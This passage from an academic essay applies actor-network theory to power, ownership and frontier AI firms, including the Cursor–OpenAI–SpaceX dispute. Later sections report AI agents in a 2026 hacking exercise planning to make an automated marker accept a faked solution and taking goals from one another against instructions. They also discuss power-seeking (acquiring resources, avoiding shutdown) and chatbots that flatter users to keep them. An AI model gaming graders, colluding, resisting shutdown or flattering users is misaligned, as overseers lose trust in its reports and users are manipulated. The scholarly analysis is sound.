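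In the following years the collectors were empty. The researchers blamed water temperature, currents, predators and disease. Then, one Christmas Eve, fishermen dredged up the scallops that had grown from the first larvae, which the researchers had put in a protected part of the bay. Colleagues, the laboratory's director and the organisations paying for the work began to doubt that anchoring was a passage point. The three researchers redesigned their equipment and set out to educate the fishermen. The setback didn't end the project, since Callon also reports that ten years after the conference there was an accepted body of knowledge about the scallops and an organised group of fishermen with privileges to defend.

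Callon can explain both how the researchers gained power over the bay and how they lost it by asking who was still playing the part assigned to them. Someone watching the 1974 conference might have said that the researchers had power, but that would not explain how they got it or lost it. Callon's comparison with voting is less convincing. He says that the difference between fishermen's delegates and anchored larvae disappears on closer analysis. It does disappear when explaining why the project stalled, because fishermen and larvae both failed to behave as their supposed representatives had. But only the fishermen could complain that their delegates had no right to commit them, and that difference matters when asking whether the project reduced anybody's influence over decisions.

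Callon also starts his account rather late, and writes that the researchers' origins and motives are "of little importance" at that point. But by then they belonged to CNEXO, a French public body for ocean research, they had been to Japan, and a conference was ready to listen to them. A deckhand with the same idea would have had to do much more to get the same hearing. The organisations that financed the work hardly appear in Callon's account until they have doubts.

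### How a small actor becomes a large one

In *Unscrewing the Big Leviathan*, Callon and Latour (1981) asked how some actors make themselves so much bigger than others. They started from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who imagined a crowd agreeing to let one sovereign speak for everybody. The sovereign is physically no larger than his subjects, but he gains his size by speaking for them. Callon and Latour kept this idea but replaced Hobbes's single agreement with a process of translation that is never quite complete.

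In actor-network theory, an actor grows by putting relations into black boxes, which means it can rely on them without noticing them. For example, a minister who wants to know a town's population asks for the census figure and doesn't have to bargain with each enumerator. The more relations an actor can treat this way, the more it can build on top of them. A macro-actor, such as a state or a large firm, is large because it holds many people and things in place. It may be no harder to describe than a small actor, because so much of what it relies on no longer needs attention.

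Black boxes can be reopened, however. EDF's plan for an electric car limited the car maker Renault to building the bodywork. *The Actor-Network Theory and the Question of Power* (Mladenović and Prodanović, 2026) describes how Renault pulled out and pursued its own idea of the car industry's future. EDF had planned a country of electric cars, but its project ended as a commercial vehicle with lead-acid batteries and limited use. On paper, EDF had been a macro-actor that included Renault, but Renault had apparently not agreed to remain part of it.

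Latour later told researchers to respond to any mention of a "system", a "structure" or an "empire" by asking, "In which building? In which bureau?" Even the headquarters of a world empire is a set of rooms, and in his view no place is bigger than any other, though some have safer connections to many more places. His questions are useful to anyone about to write that "capital" or "Big Tech" did something. Latour explains size in terms of connections, but the inequality remains, because having safer connections to more places is what most people mean by being bigger.

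### Why some power lasts

Most power is less fragile than the researchers' hold on the bay, even if every link has to be renewed each day. In *Technology is Society Made Durable*, Latour (1991) explains this by arguing that artefacts make social forces last. He argues that social theorists have trouble explaining order and power partly because they overlook the role of things in both.

Latour's example is a hotel whose guests take their room keys when they go out. Keymolen (2018) retells and updates it in *Trust in the networked era*. The manager asks guests to leave their keys at the desk and then puts up a sign, but neither has much effect. Finally, an inventor attaches a heavy metal weight to each key, and most guests hand it in because they don't want to carry the weight around Paris. In Latour's terms, the manager's order has changed along the way. He wanted guests to return their keys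 out of consideration, but he no longer depends on their sense of duty, and their wish to be rid of the weight serves him just as well.

Keymolen adds that guests can still leave with the key, so the manager still trusts them a little. Plastic key cards made this unimportant, since a lost card costs almost nothing to replace. In 2014, Hilton invested 500 million dollars in a digital system with an app that lets guests open their doors by phone. A phone key can also collect information about the guest, who has little control over what the hotel does with it. A guest with a phone key therefore depends on the hotel's good conduct, whereas the hotel used to depend on guests remembering to return metal keys. So a durable device may last only until something cheaper replaces it, and the replacement can shift the advantage between the same two parties without anyone having argued about it.

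In his contribution to the same 1991 collection, Callon treats irreversibility as a matter of degree. A translation is more irreversible the harder it is to return to when it was one option among several, and the more it shapes later translations. An employer that buys screening software can cancel the contract, as Chang pointed out. But after ten years it may have let its experienced recruiters go, and its managers may only ever have chosen from a ranked list. The employer still has the same right to cancel, but using it is now much harder. Irreversibility matters here because a loss of power has to last to count as disempowerment.

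Latour said in 1986 that nobody can hoard power, and five years later he explained how things make it last. These claims are compatible because people can store up the means of getting others to comply. The hotel manager can keep a supply of metal key weights, but they produce obedience only as long as guests find them a nuisance, and a guest with a car outside might not. Such means are still a large part of what people envy in the powerful.

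### A frontier AI company

Callon's four steps fit a frontier AI company, meaning one that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Such a company often says publicly that governments seeking security, firms seeking productivity and patients seeking cures all need more capable models first. This is problematisation, much as in the scallop study, because the company defines what others want and presents its own programme as the way to get it. The next step is interessement, in which the company tries to keep allies from moving to rivals, using long contracts for computing power and shares that employees receive only if they stay. Enrolment requires developers to build products on the model, courts to tolerate its use of copyrighted text, and the model to perform roughly as the sales staff promised. Mobilisation relies on test scores. Results from a few thousand questions are taken to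 represent how the model will behave with millions of users, as a hundred larvae were taken to represent the scallops of a whole bay.

Vertesi and colleagues listed much of what such a company has to hold together, including chips, data centres, loans and labour. Some of these are passage points that the company depends on. Nvidia designs many of the most advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes. A data centre also needs a connection to the electricity grid, and waiting for one can delay even a very rich company. The company controls other passage points. A developer whose product runs on its model has to accept its prices and terms, and an outside researcher who wants to study the inside of the model has to ask permission. How obligatory these are depends on what else is available. If a rival's model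 or a freely downloadable one works nearly as well, the developer can switch to it. People can therefore check whether something is a passage point by finding out who could avoid it and how difficult that would be.

Events at OpenAI in November 2023 show the difference between having power and getting people to act. The board of the nonprofit that controlled the company had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The directors had formal power but could not get enough people to carry out their decision, which fits the translation model almost exactly. The model is less useful for explaining why these particular people counted for so much. Many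 employees had shares they hoped to sell at a high price, and Microsoft had money and computers to offer. In Callon's terms, these are simply more links, which leaves unexplained why property is such a strong one.

### People outside the network, and people who pay for it

The political theorist Langdon Winner attacked this style of research in his 1993 article "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty". His main target was the broader school of social constructivism, which explains technologies by the choices of the groups involved in making them, but he included Latour and Callon. He argued that researchers who follow the participants in a controversy will miss people who were not invited to take part, even if the result harms them. He also thought they missed the deeper economic and cultural conditions that determine which options are open to debate.

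A defender of ANT can reply that a researcher may start anywhere. Callon followed three scientists, but he could have followed a deckhand, and someone studying hiring software could begin with the applicants, who signed no contract with the vendor. This only partly answers the complaint, because the method gives no reason to choose such a starting point, and people with offices and published reports are easier to follow. Winner's point about options that never come up is harder to answer, because a proposal that nobody made leaves no record to follow. A researcher could look for another country or period in which somebody did make it, but following the links in one case will not produce that comparison.

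Susan Leigh Star, who was closer to ANT, wrote a chapter for the same collection as Latour's on the hotel key. She was allergic to onions. Ordering a hamburger without them at McDonald's meant a long wait while everyone else ate, so she found it quicker to take the standard one and scrape the onions off. Star accepted that McDonald's is a stable network, but she asked for whom it is stable, and who does the extra work of fitting in when they are not the customer its designers had in mind. Job applicants do similar work when they rewrite a résumé to suit what they guess the software selects for, and no vendor counts these hours in the cost of screening.

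Star adds that people can hold a network together without belonging to it in any way that benefits them. This is compatible with the claim that power is an effect of assembling others, but Callon's scheme tends to hide it because it describes success from the assembler's side. Once everyone has accepted a role, the scheme has no obvious way to distinguish a person who likes the role from one who puts up with it for lack of another.

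In his introduction to *A Sociology of Monsters*, John Law (1991), one of ANT's founders, wrote that much of the best work in STS was "more or less blind to the great distributions", meaning class, race and gender, and called this charge at least partly fair. In defence of STS, he said that it was tiny compared with sociology and could not do everything at once. He also thought it could offer critics of injustice a habit of suspicion when anyone says that an arrangement has to be as it is. Fuller (2000), in *Why Science Studies Has Never Been Critical of Science*, was much less forgiving, and described ANT as little more than a strategic adaptation to changes such as "the democratization of expertise". That might explain why ANT did well in its time, but it would not show that Callon's analysis of the scallops was wrong.

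### Social structure, domination and capitalism

Mills grants that researchers must show how a structure works, not just name it, and that sociologists have often treated "society" as if it were a person. But he objects that Latour denies structures any causal power. Apple, the European Central Bank and the Vatican have no clear physical edges, but they are real, and nobody can explain much about the present without mentioning what they can do. Mills thinks the same, with more caution, of patriarchy. A researcher who finds lower pay and more sexual violence for women across a society has found a pattern that deserves the name, even though patriarchy is not a hidden being behind it.

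Latour says he never wanted to ban the ordinary vocabulary of sociology. He wrote in 2005 that giving it up altogether "would be silly as well as pedantic", since it works as shorthand for whatever people have already assembled. Mills replies that it is very hard to tell when the shorthand is good enough, and he comes close to making a stronger argument. Suppose a researcher traces every form, meeting and spreadsheet behind one woman's low salary. She might conclude that an unhelpful manager was to blame. She would have to compare hundreds of firms to learn that women earn less under helpful managers too. That pattern is evidence about causes, and tracing one network is a poor way to find it.

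Mills also accuses ANT of applying its rule of symmetry inconsistently. Latour scolds critical sociologists for forcing their categories on the people they study, but Callon tells researchers not to denounce economists for their simplified models and to study how those models help build markets. If the symmetrical approach covers everyone, then sociologists who talk about class are also trying to enrol people in a project, and they deserve the same patient description. This seems right, and ANT can accept it by giving up only some of Latour's attacks on those sociologists.

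Susanne Lettow and Paul Rekret object from further left to new materialism, a wider philosophical movement that gives matter an active part in events and draws on Latour among others. Lettow argues that theorists who put all entities on one level can no longer analyse domination, the lasting subordination of some people to others. Rekret argues that capitalism produced the split between mind and matter in practice, for instance by separating the people who plan work from those who do it with their hands, so philosophers cannot undo it just by correcting their theory of matter.

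ANT can describe domination. An employer and an applicant may both need a hiring platform, but if the employer can leave it at the end of the year and the applicant has to use it at every firm in town, the applicant depends more on this passage point. ANT does not require researchers to ask about this inequality, which is the fair part of Lettow's criticism. Rekret's argument is a weaker objection to ANT than to philosophers who expect a change of vocabulary to have political results. Callon could describe planners and manual workers in the same terms and still report that the planners give the orders.

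The political theorist Mads Ejsing defends actor-network theory as compatible with criticism of capitalism. This seems right, since someone can believe that capitalism consists of contracts, machines, habits and courts that people have to keep connecting, and also believe that it is unjust. But the claim is modest, because the reasons for calling capitalism unjust still have to come from outside the theory, and someone who admires capitalism could accept the same description.

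Mladenović and Prodanović propose combining ANT with other theories. They call capitalism an exceptionally strong network, in which banks, law and digital technology support one another so closely that change becomes very difficult. ANT helps to identify these connections, they argue, but it has not explained well enough why some arrangements are so much more stable than others, and it offers no guidance on breaking them. They suggest using ANT to study fluid situations and other theories to study the lasting results, with a standard for judging inequality taken from critical theorists such as Nancy Fraser and Judith Butler. Their complaint about stability is justified, because Callon defined irreversibility but gave no way to predict how much of it a particular network will have.

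They are less convincing when they write that power "flows across the network", because this treats power as a substance, which Latour said it was not. They are also encouraged by the idea that small changes in relations can have very large effects, as they did in Pasteur's work on microbes. This sometimes happens. When Renault left, EDF's vision of an electric future was reduced to a minor commercial vehicle. But a network can also survive the loss of many members. Hundreds of American banks failed in the years after 2008, and governments and central banks kept the financial system going without them.

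## What ownership is in a network of people and things

Latour argues that nobody can hoard power, but people do own banks, patents and data centres. Lawyers commonly describe ownership as a relation between people about a thing. The owner of a field can farm it, rent it out or keep everyone else off it, and the police and courts will help enforce those rights. This description is compatible with ANT, since the owner needs a land registry, a fence and neighbours who respect both. But it does not explain why one person can exclude the others when a ploughman, a drainage engineer and earthworms also helped make the field valuable.

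### Where a network stops

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern took up this problem in her 1996 essay "Cutting the Network". Her fieldwork in Papua New Guinea had taught her to see relations as involving things as well as people, so nonhuman actors did not bother her as they did many sociologists. According to *Networks*, she differed from Latour over scale and over how ownership cuts networks short. She starts from the premise that a network has no natural end. Someone who traces a blood test back to its makers will find a laboratory, then the laboratory's suppliers, the patients who gave blood and the teachers who trained the technicians. Any account of the test has to stop somewhere, and the people involved also have to set a limit when they decide who gets paid.

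Strathern uses a patent as her example. In the late 1980s, researchers at Chiron, a Californian biotechnology company, identified the hepatitis C virus, and Chiron patented a test for it along with parts of the virus's genetic sequence. Scientists elsewhere had worked on the problem for years. Strathern contrasts forty names on a scientific paper with six on a patent application. More than six people had collaborated, but in her view the prospect of owning something valuable cut the list at six.

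A property claim therefore depends on a decision about whose contribution counts. US patent law counts only people who helped conceive the invention, so someone who supplied samples or ran experiments under instruction usually gets nothing from the patent. Daniel Bradley, a virologist at the US Centers for Disease Control, had supplied the infected chimpanzee plasma in which Chiron's researchers found the virus. He accepted a settlement in 1990, and the courts held him to it when he later sued for recognition as an inventor. When Indigenous peoples claimed a share in patents based on their knowledge, officials treated that knowledge as already public, and so as nobody's invention, which left companies free to patent what they made from it.

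People cut networks in other ways too. Strathern discusses Melanesian exchanges in which a payment at a marriage or a death can end a chain of claims. Prize committees also cut networks. Michael Houghton, who led the Chiron team, turned down a Canadian award in 2013 because it left out two of his colleagues, but in 2020 he accepted a Nobel Prize that also left them out. A prize committee cannot stop the people it passes over from using the discovery, whereas Chiron could charge anyone who wanted to test blood for hepatitis C.

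Some cut is probably necessary. If each of the forty authors, the patients and the suppliers could forbid the use of a test, it might never reach a hospital. The legal scholars Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg gave a similar warning about biomedical patents in 1998. So a critic has to show that a patent leaves out the wrong people or gives the others too much, not just that it leaves people out. Strathern's essay gives no standard for judging who should be left out or how much the others should get.

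### What a contract leaves out

Callon's 1998 essay on "framing" and "overflowing" describes something similar in markets. Before two parties can make a deal, they have to agree on what belongs to it and ignore everything else. Callon calls this framing, a term he took from the sociologist Erving Goffman. Framing requires meters, invoices, specifications and lawyers. Overflows are the effects that fall outside the deal. A factory and its customer can agree on a price for chemicals without mentioning the neighbours who breathe the fumes. Economists call these effects externalities and usually treat them as exceptions that a tax or a better-defined right can fix. Callon thinks that overflowing is normal and that complete framing is impossible, partly because whatever makes a deal work also connects it to the outside. For example, an engineer hired for her experience will take what she learns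 at the company to her next employer.

Callon argues that people can negotiate over an overflow, an effect that the contract doesn't mention, only after someone has measured it and traced it to a source. The factory's neighbours need air readings before they can demand anything, and the factory has little reason to pay for them. This point is more useful than the bare claim that overflowing is normal, since every contract leaves out some effects and most of them don't matter.

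More recent work in STS asks how owners turn their claims into lasting income. In *Assetization* (2020), Kean Birch and Fabian Muniesa define an asset, roughly, as something that people can own or control, trade, and value for the income they expect from it. A baker sells a loaf once, but the owner of a patent or a toll road can charge for access again and again without giving it up. Capitalisation is the calculation that turns expected income into a present value. In the simplest case, an asset that brings in $R$ a year for $T$ years has the value

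$$V = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{R}{(1+r)^t}$$

for an investor who wants a yearly return of $r$. At a return of 10 percent, a licence that earns 10 million dollars a year for ten years is worth about 61 million dollars today. If the holder expects to lose it after two years, it is worth about 17 million, although the thing under licence is the same. An owner who has sold shares or borrowed money on the strength of the higher figure has a strong reason to make sure that nobody gets free access in the third year. Capitalisation thus gives people a motive to keep up for a decade a cut that they could otherwise have let lapse.

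Birch and two colleagues reported in 2021 that the largest American technology firms focused less on claiming to own personal data than on counting their users, measuring how much those users did, and turning these figures into something investors could value. The firms' asset may therefore be these measures of users rather than the personal data itself.

### Who contributes to a frontier model

A frontier AI model is physically a large file of numbers called weights. A company's computers adjust these numbers until the model predicts its training text well, then adjust them further using people's ratings of its answers. Many people and companies contribute to the model, but few of them own any part of it. They include the people who wrote the text, the raters, the chip makers, the cloud companies that house the computers, the engineers, and the users whose conversations help improve the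 next version.

Copyright law leaves most writers with no claim on the models trained on their work. It protects the wording of a text but not its facts, ideas or general style, and a US judge ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic had needed no permission to train on books it had bought. Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, and it agreed to settle that part of the case for 1.5 billion dollars, or about 3,000 dollars a book for roughly 480,000 books. A book qualified only if someone had registered it with the US Copyright Office in time, so novelists whose publishers had never done so got nothing. Even the authors who received money gained no say over the model. People who post online usually have an even weaker claim. In 2024 Reddit licensed its users' posts to Google for a reported 60 million dollars a year, under terms the users had accepted when they signed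 up.

Contracts settle what most of the others can claim. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts paid the outsourcing firm $12.50 an hour for the work. The workers had no further claim on what the model later earned. Engineers also sign over their inventions, but many receive shares. Nvidia keeps no claim on what customers do with its chips, but charges a high price for them. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI with money and computing power, got much more. In October 2025 the two companies announced that Microsoft would hold about 27 percent of OpenAI and could use its models until 2032.

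Users generally accept terms that let the company train on their conversations unless they opt out, and that forbid them to train a competing model on its model's answers. The company can partly enforce these terms because it keeps the weights on computers it controls and sends out only the answers. Lawyers still disagree about whether copyright covers weights, since no person wrote them, so the company relies heavily on secrecy and passwords to protect the weights.

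A company that publishes a model's weights gives up most of this control. According to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, the coding platform Cursor built its model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI. Moonshot could not turn Composer 2 off. The pressure on Cursor came from two US House committees investigating Chinese models, and Cursor told them it would explore phasing such models out.

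### Cursor and OpenAI

Cursor also depended on models it could not download, including OpenAI's. In April 2026 it made an agreement with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which had already absorbed his AI company xAI. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout* reports that SpaceX could either buy Cursor for 60 billion dollars or pay a break-up fee of 10 billion. SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date.

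OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company made the decision because it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) explains that the admission concerned distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation is a clear case of overflowing, because OpenAI cannot sell an answer without also handing over a little of what makes the model valuable.

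OpenAI could cancel because its contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to do so after a change of control. Cursor had much the same code, staff and customers the day after the sale as the day before, and OpenAI would presumably have kept supplying it if the shares had not been sold. The case therefore separates the effect of ownership from other factors unusually well.

The cutoff would have affected Cursor less than the announcement suggested. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, complained that his firm had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure", but he also put OpenAI's share of user traffic at about 5 percent. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that developers could have kept using the models inside Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts, or through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. Anthropic promised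 more computing power for its own models in Cursor. OpenAI was therefore a weak passage point for Cursor as a whole, though perhaps a strong one for a team that had built its work around a particular OpenAI model.

On 12 November, OpenAI extended the access, and Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that it set no new date. SpaceX renamed Cursor to Grok Build at the end of that month. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement that kept its models in the product and added Astra, the advanced model it had refused to supply in August. The agreement includes stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), but neither company disclosed the financial terms. OpenAI has not explained why it now trusts a product with the same owner. Clubic repeats unconfirmed guesses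 from the news site TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock market listing and that SpaceX would like OpenAI as a customer for its data centres.

So the change of owner put the connection at risk but did not determine what happened to it. Each company had something the other could use, and they bargained. The developers, whom OpenAI had called the people most affected, took no part. They kept their models, but apart from threatening to take their business elsewhere, they had no more influence over the outcome in December than in August.

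### Dead labour

A Marxist might say that a bargain between two companies is the wrong place to look. The geographers Scott Kirsch and Don Mitchell made the general case against ANT in a 2004 article, "The Nature of Things", using Marx's idea of dead labour. Earlier workers made the machine, but because they had sold their working time, it belongs to whoever paid for their labour. Its owner can use it to set the pace for other workers or to do without them. On this view, the machine's apparent power is a relation between classes, which is close to Hornborg's point about fetishism. Kirsch and Mitchell object that a flat description, which puts workers, machines and owners on one level, leaves out this history. It may record every connection without explaining why the connections so regularly favour the same side.

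In one respect, the argument fits AI better than it fitted a cotton mill. A translator whose published work helped train a model may find that agencies now offer her a lower rate for correcting its translations, so she competes with something made partly from her own past work. But Marx's account of wages, which fits the Kenyan raters much more closely, does not explain how the developer came to profit from her work, because she never sold it to the developer.

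A defender of ANT can reply that dead labour stays in someone's possession only because people renew the contracts, guard the weights and pay the lawyers. ANT researchers are good at finding out who these people are. Vertesi and colleagues do some of this for AI, drawing on economic sociology. They describe how dominant firms press governments to enforce property rights and to write rules that new competitors cannot afford to meet, and how the big cloud providers have moved from ordinary supply contracts to investing in, partnering with and buying companies at each level of the industry. On this view, class relations are real but people must constantly maintain them, and a close description shows where someone could interrupt that work. The Anthropic settlement supports this reply somewhat, because a registration form helped to determine which authors the company had to pay.

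This answers the charge that ANT has to leave class out, but ANT has more trouble explaining why the same side keeps winning. A researcher could follow OpenAI's dealings with the Kenyan workers and with Microsoft, describe both perfectly, and still not explain why the workers got two dollars an hour and Microsoft got a 27 percent stake. The obvious explanation is that, before anyone drafted a contract, Microsoft could have put its money elsewhere and the workers badly needed the wages. ANT researchers can trace that by following both parties further back, though nothing in their method prompts them to.

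Marxists also have trouble explaining people who own little equipment and still do well. The employees who got Altman reinstated at OpenAI owned no data centres, but the company could hardly have replaced them. Their skills were scarce enough that they could leave, which most people can do only if they have money.

Gane and Burrows (2026), in *Sociology and the Politics of AI*, also put private ownership at the centre. They describe a sequence in which a company installs a system in a public service, the service comes to depend on it, and democratic oversight arrives only afterwards. One of their examples is the contract between Palantir, an American data-analysis company, and Britain's National Health Service, first valued at £330 million and later reported as potentially worth £500 million. They trace ideas that investors and founders share, but acknowledge that they do not show those ideas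 caused the results. Their sequence also depends on how hard the system is to replace, as well as on who owns it. Hospitals use word processors owned by private companies, but this causes little concern because a hospital could buy another. The health service loses influence to Palantir to the extent that it could not replace the system.

### What an owner gets to decide

No contract can cover every situation, so in 1986 the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart defined the owner of an asset as whoever decides how it is used in the situations the contracts leave out. An owner can sign away a long list of particular rights and still keep every right that is not on the list. If Callon is right that every contract leaves something out, the owner keeps a lot. SpaceX could rename Cursor without asking the programmers who used it every day, and it can decide which companies' models to offer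 next year unless it has promised otherwise.

Like other relations in a network, ownership has to be maintained, and it fails without courts, locks and people who comply. Its effects are more unusual, because an owner can usually cut other people off from the asset, while they can only withdraw themselves. How much this power lets the owner decide the other relations depends on what alternatives those people have. It left the Kenyan raters with almost nothing to bargain over, but it gave OpenAI much less of a hold over Cursor, which had other suppliers and a rich new parent company. The claim that ownership decides everything else is therefore true only of some networks, and the quickest way to check is to ask who could leave without losing too much.

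Grossman and Hart had in mind assets such as factories and lists of insurance clients. Their definition divides control among people and assumes that the asset will not act on its own in situations the contracts do not cover.

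## Machines that pursue goals

In Grossman and Hart's theory, the owner decides what happens in every situation that the contracts don't cover. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer with little supervision, can encounter such a situation and choose what to do before its owner knows about it. Actor-network theorists developed their vocabulary by studying door-closers, speed bumps and scallop larvae, which don't make such choices. Terms broad enough to cover both these examples and AI agents may miss what is distinctive about the agents.

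In 1890 the psychologist William James compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. If a card blocks the filings, they press against it, but if a wall blocks Romeo, he finds a way over or round it. The filings' path is fixed, whether or not it leads to the magnet, while Romeo changes his path to reach Juliet. Latour's door-closer is like the filings. If someone wedges a shoe in the door, the spring pushes against the shoe until someone takes it away.

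AI agents can now go on changing their path for days. In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of them to work on hacking exercises, and many ran for several days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that tried one approach after another, kept notes and handed unfinished work to agents with more of their budget left. (METR is a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do.)

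### People, agents and hammers

Several researchers in or near STS accepted that things matter but wanted to keep some difference between people and machines. One was Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. In the early 1980s she filmed pairs of people struggling with a photocopier that had a computerised help system. The designers had given the machine a plan for each job, and it treated whatever the users did as a step in that plan. But it could register only a few events, such as a button press or a closed cover, while the users could watch each other, argue about the instructions and change their minds. If a misunderstanding produced the expected button presses, the machine continued without detecting it.

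Suchman took up ANT in *Human–Machine Reconfigurations* (2007), an enlarged edition of her book on this study. She agreed that people and artefacts make each other what they are, but argued that they do so in different ways, because people configure the networks that also shape them. On this account, people have configured both the hammer and the AI agent, and the agent differs mainly in how much human work lies behind its apparent independence.

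Suchman's observation about access holds up better than one might expect. An agent that can search the web and read log files has far more information about its situation than the copier did, yet the July agents seriously misjudged how OpenAI would mark their work. Her claim about configuring is harder to defend, because those agents turned a software store into a message board and gave one another jobs. Her defenders could reply that engineers at OpenAI had configured the agents first, but parents and schools also configure people first.

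Andrew Pickering, a physicist who became a sociologist of science, argued that people differ from machines in having intentions. *The Mangle of Practice* (1995) describes how Donald Glaser invented the bubble chamber, a device that shows the tracks of particles in a liquid. Glaser wanted to study cosmic rays on a small scale, but his chambers could not respond in time to rays that arrived unpredictably. He took them instead to particle accelerators, where physicists knew when the particles would come. Pickering calls the chambers' failure resistance and Glaser's change of plan accommodation. The scientist's goal changes along with the machine, as if both had gone through a mangle, an old device for wringing laundry.

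For Pickering, a bubble chamber acts as much as Glaser does, but only Glaser imagines something that does not exist yet and tries to bring it about. Pickering saw no reason to suppose that televisions or strands of DNA do this. A hammer can resist a carpenter's plans but has no plans of its own, and in 1995 he would presumably have put computer programs in the same category. His view rested on a lack of evidence, so new evidence can count against it. The transcripts from July contain plans for things that did not exist yet, such as a way to make an automated marker accept a faked solution. The agents revised the plans that failed, so resistance and accommodation both occurred within the machines' own work.

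The German sociologists Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer proposed in 2002 to treat agency as a matter of degree. At the lowest of their three levels, something makes a change. At the middle level, it could have done otherwise and selects among options. At the highest, intentions explain its behaviour, and it can reflect on them. A hammer reaches the lowest level when somebody swings it, and a chess program reaches the middle one. A person can reach all three, but may drive home without reaching the highest. An AI agent clearly selects among options. It also writes out reasons as it works, but researchers do not yet know how far those reasons govern what it does.

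Rammert later graded machines more finely, as passive, semi-active, reactive, pro-active or co-operative, according to Schreiber's *Reconsidering Agency in the Age of AI* (2024). The July agents would rank at or near the top, since they started work that no human had asked for and divided it among themselves. But the scale measures how active a machine is, not whom its activity serves. It gives the same grade to an agent that co-operates with its owner and to one that co-operates with other agents against the owner's instructions, so the scale alone can't show who is losing power.

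In *Unthought* (2017), the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles defines cognition as a process that interprets information within a context that connects it with meaning. People, animals, plants and many computer systems do this, while hammers and glaciers do not. A glacier, for example, cannot choose between a sunny plain and a shady valley. A cognitive assemblage is an arrangement through which such interpretations and choices pass, like the sensors, software and engineers that run the traffic lights of Los Angeles. Under Hayles's definition, an AI agent and a person both have cognition, and they differ in that the person is also conscious. Her definition excludes speed bumps, which Latour could not exclude. But it includes plants that turn towards the light and Workday's scoring model, so it is little help in identifying systems that plan over several days.

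Schreiber wants to define agency by its effects, in the spirit of ANT, which would make the speed bump an agent again. I​t is more useful to apply a distinction he borrows from the computer scientist Tom Ziemke. A system has operational autonomy if it can carry out set tasks without outside control, and behavioural autonomy if it steers itself by its own motives or self-imposed goals. The July agents were somewhere between the two, because OpenAI had given them their tasks but they took further goals from one another. Schreiber adds that recognising agency in machines takes nothing away from humans, since the question is who participates, not how agency is distributed. This may be true of the word "agency", but people can still lose influence over a particular decision. A recruiter who never sees a rejected file, for example, had no say in the rejection.

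In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) wants criminologists to use ANT to study AI agents that interact without human involvement. He divides their agency into computational, social and legal layers, and welcomes ANT because it does not rank humans above nonhumans. He says ANT is needed now because recent agents can communicate, plan and perceive, unlike the statistical tools criminologists used before. But ANT treats those older tools as actants too, so the difference that makes his subject urgent comes from outside ANT.

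### A fourth actor beside people, states and firms

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that lawmakers go wrong because they keep comparing AI to something familiar. They write safety rules for the point of sale if they call it a product, and rules about content if they call it a platform. The paper proposes treating certain advanced AI systems as a fourth societal actor, alongside People, the State and Enterprises. It tracks how these four hold economic, epistemic (over what people can know), narrative, authoritative and physical power over one another, and calls for checks and balances among them, an idea it borrows from constitutional law.

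They describe this as a "functional, not ontological, claim". It rests on an AI system deciding important matters, coordinating activity on a large scale and limiting people's choices, whether or not the system is conscious or a person. Their examples include systems that screen job applicants, decide on loans and select the news people see.

There is a decent argument for treating an AI system as an actor separate from its owner. Shareholders own a firm, yet people normally say that the firm closed a factory, so having an owner does not by itself stop something from being an actor. But a firm can hold property, sign contracts, defend itself in court and replace its directors without ceasing to exist, while current AI systems depend on an enterprise or a state for their servers, budget and continued operation. An enterprise that checks its own model can switch it off, whereas a court and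 a president cannot do that to each other. The enterprise might also find it convenient to blame the model if it counted as a separate actor.

A system can also pass the functional test without pursuing anything. If Mobley is right about Workday's software, it would pass with no aims of its own. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues could answer that the test leaves out aims deliberately, since an applicant loses the job either way. That is true for the applicant, but aims still matter to someone deciding how to control the system, because a scoring rule stays as its makers set it, while an agent may look for a way around the control.

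### Power-seeking without motives

AI safety researchers often use "power-seeking" for a danger that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2012. Almost any goal is easier for a system to reach if it has more resources, and harder if it has been switched off. A sufficiently capable system might therefore try to gain resources and avoid shutdown, whatever its final goal. *From apocalyptic dystopia to banal reality* (2026), an article in the journal *Thesis Eleven*, calls this kind of forecast a supernatural story in technical language. It keeps the term "power-seeking" but redefines it as a possible part of any nonhuman's programme of action, in Latour's sense.

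Under the new definition, a nonhuman actor seeks power when it tends to extend what it does now in ways that would later give it more ability to act or more control over others. It may do this alone or with other actors, and the tendency can come and go. The actor need not be conscious or intelligent. The article applies the definition to warships and even draft regulations, and places chatbots on the same continuum as hammers.

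Chatbots are the main example. Their makers say that better models require more data and computing power, so today's chatbot is always inferior to one that nobody has built yet. A chatbot is therefore part of an arrangement that keeps trying to grow. It keeps its users by flattering them, remembering what they said and deferring to them, while gathering new data. The article cites American research from 2026 in which people who used flattering chatbots found them more moral and trustworthy than less flattering ones, and were less likely to apologise for abusive behaviour afterwards.

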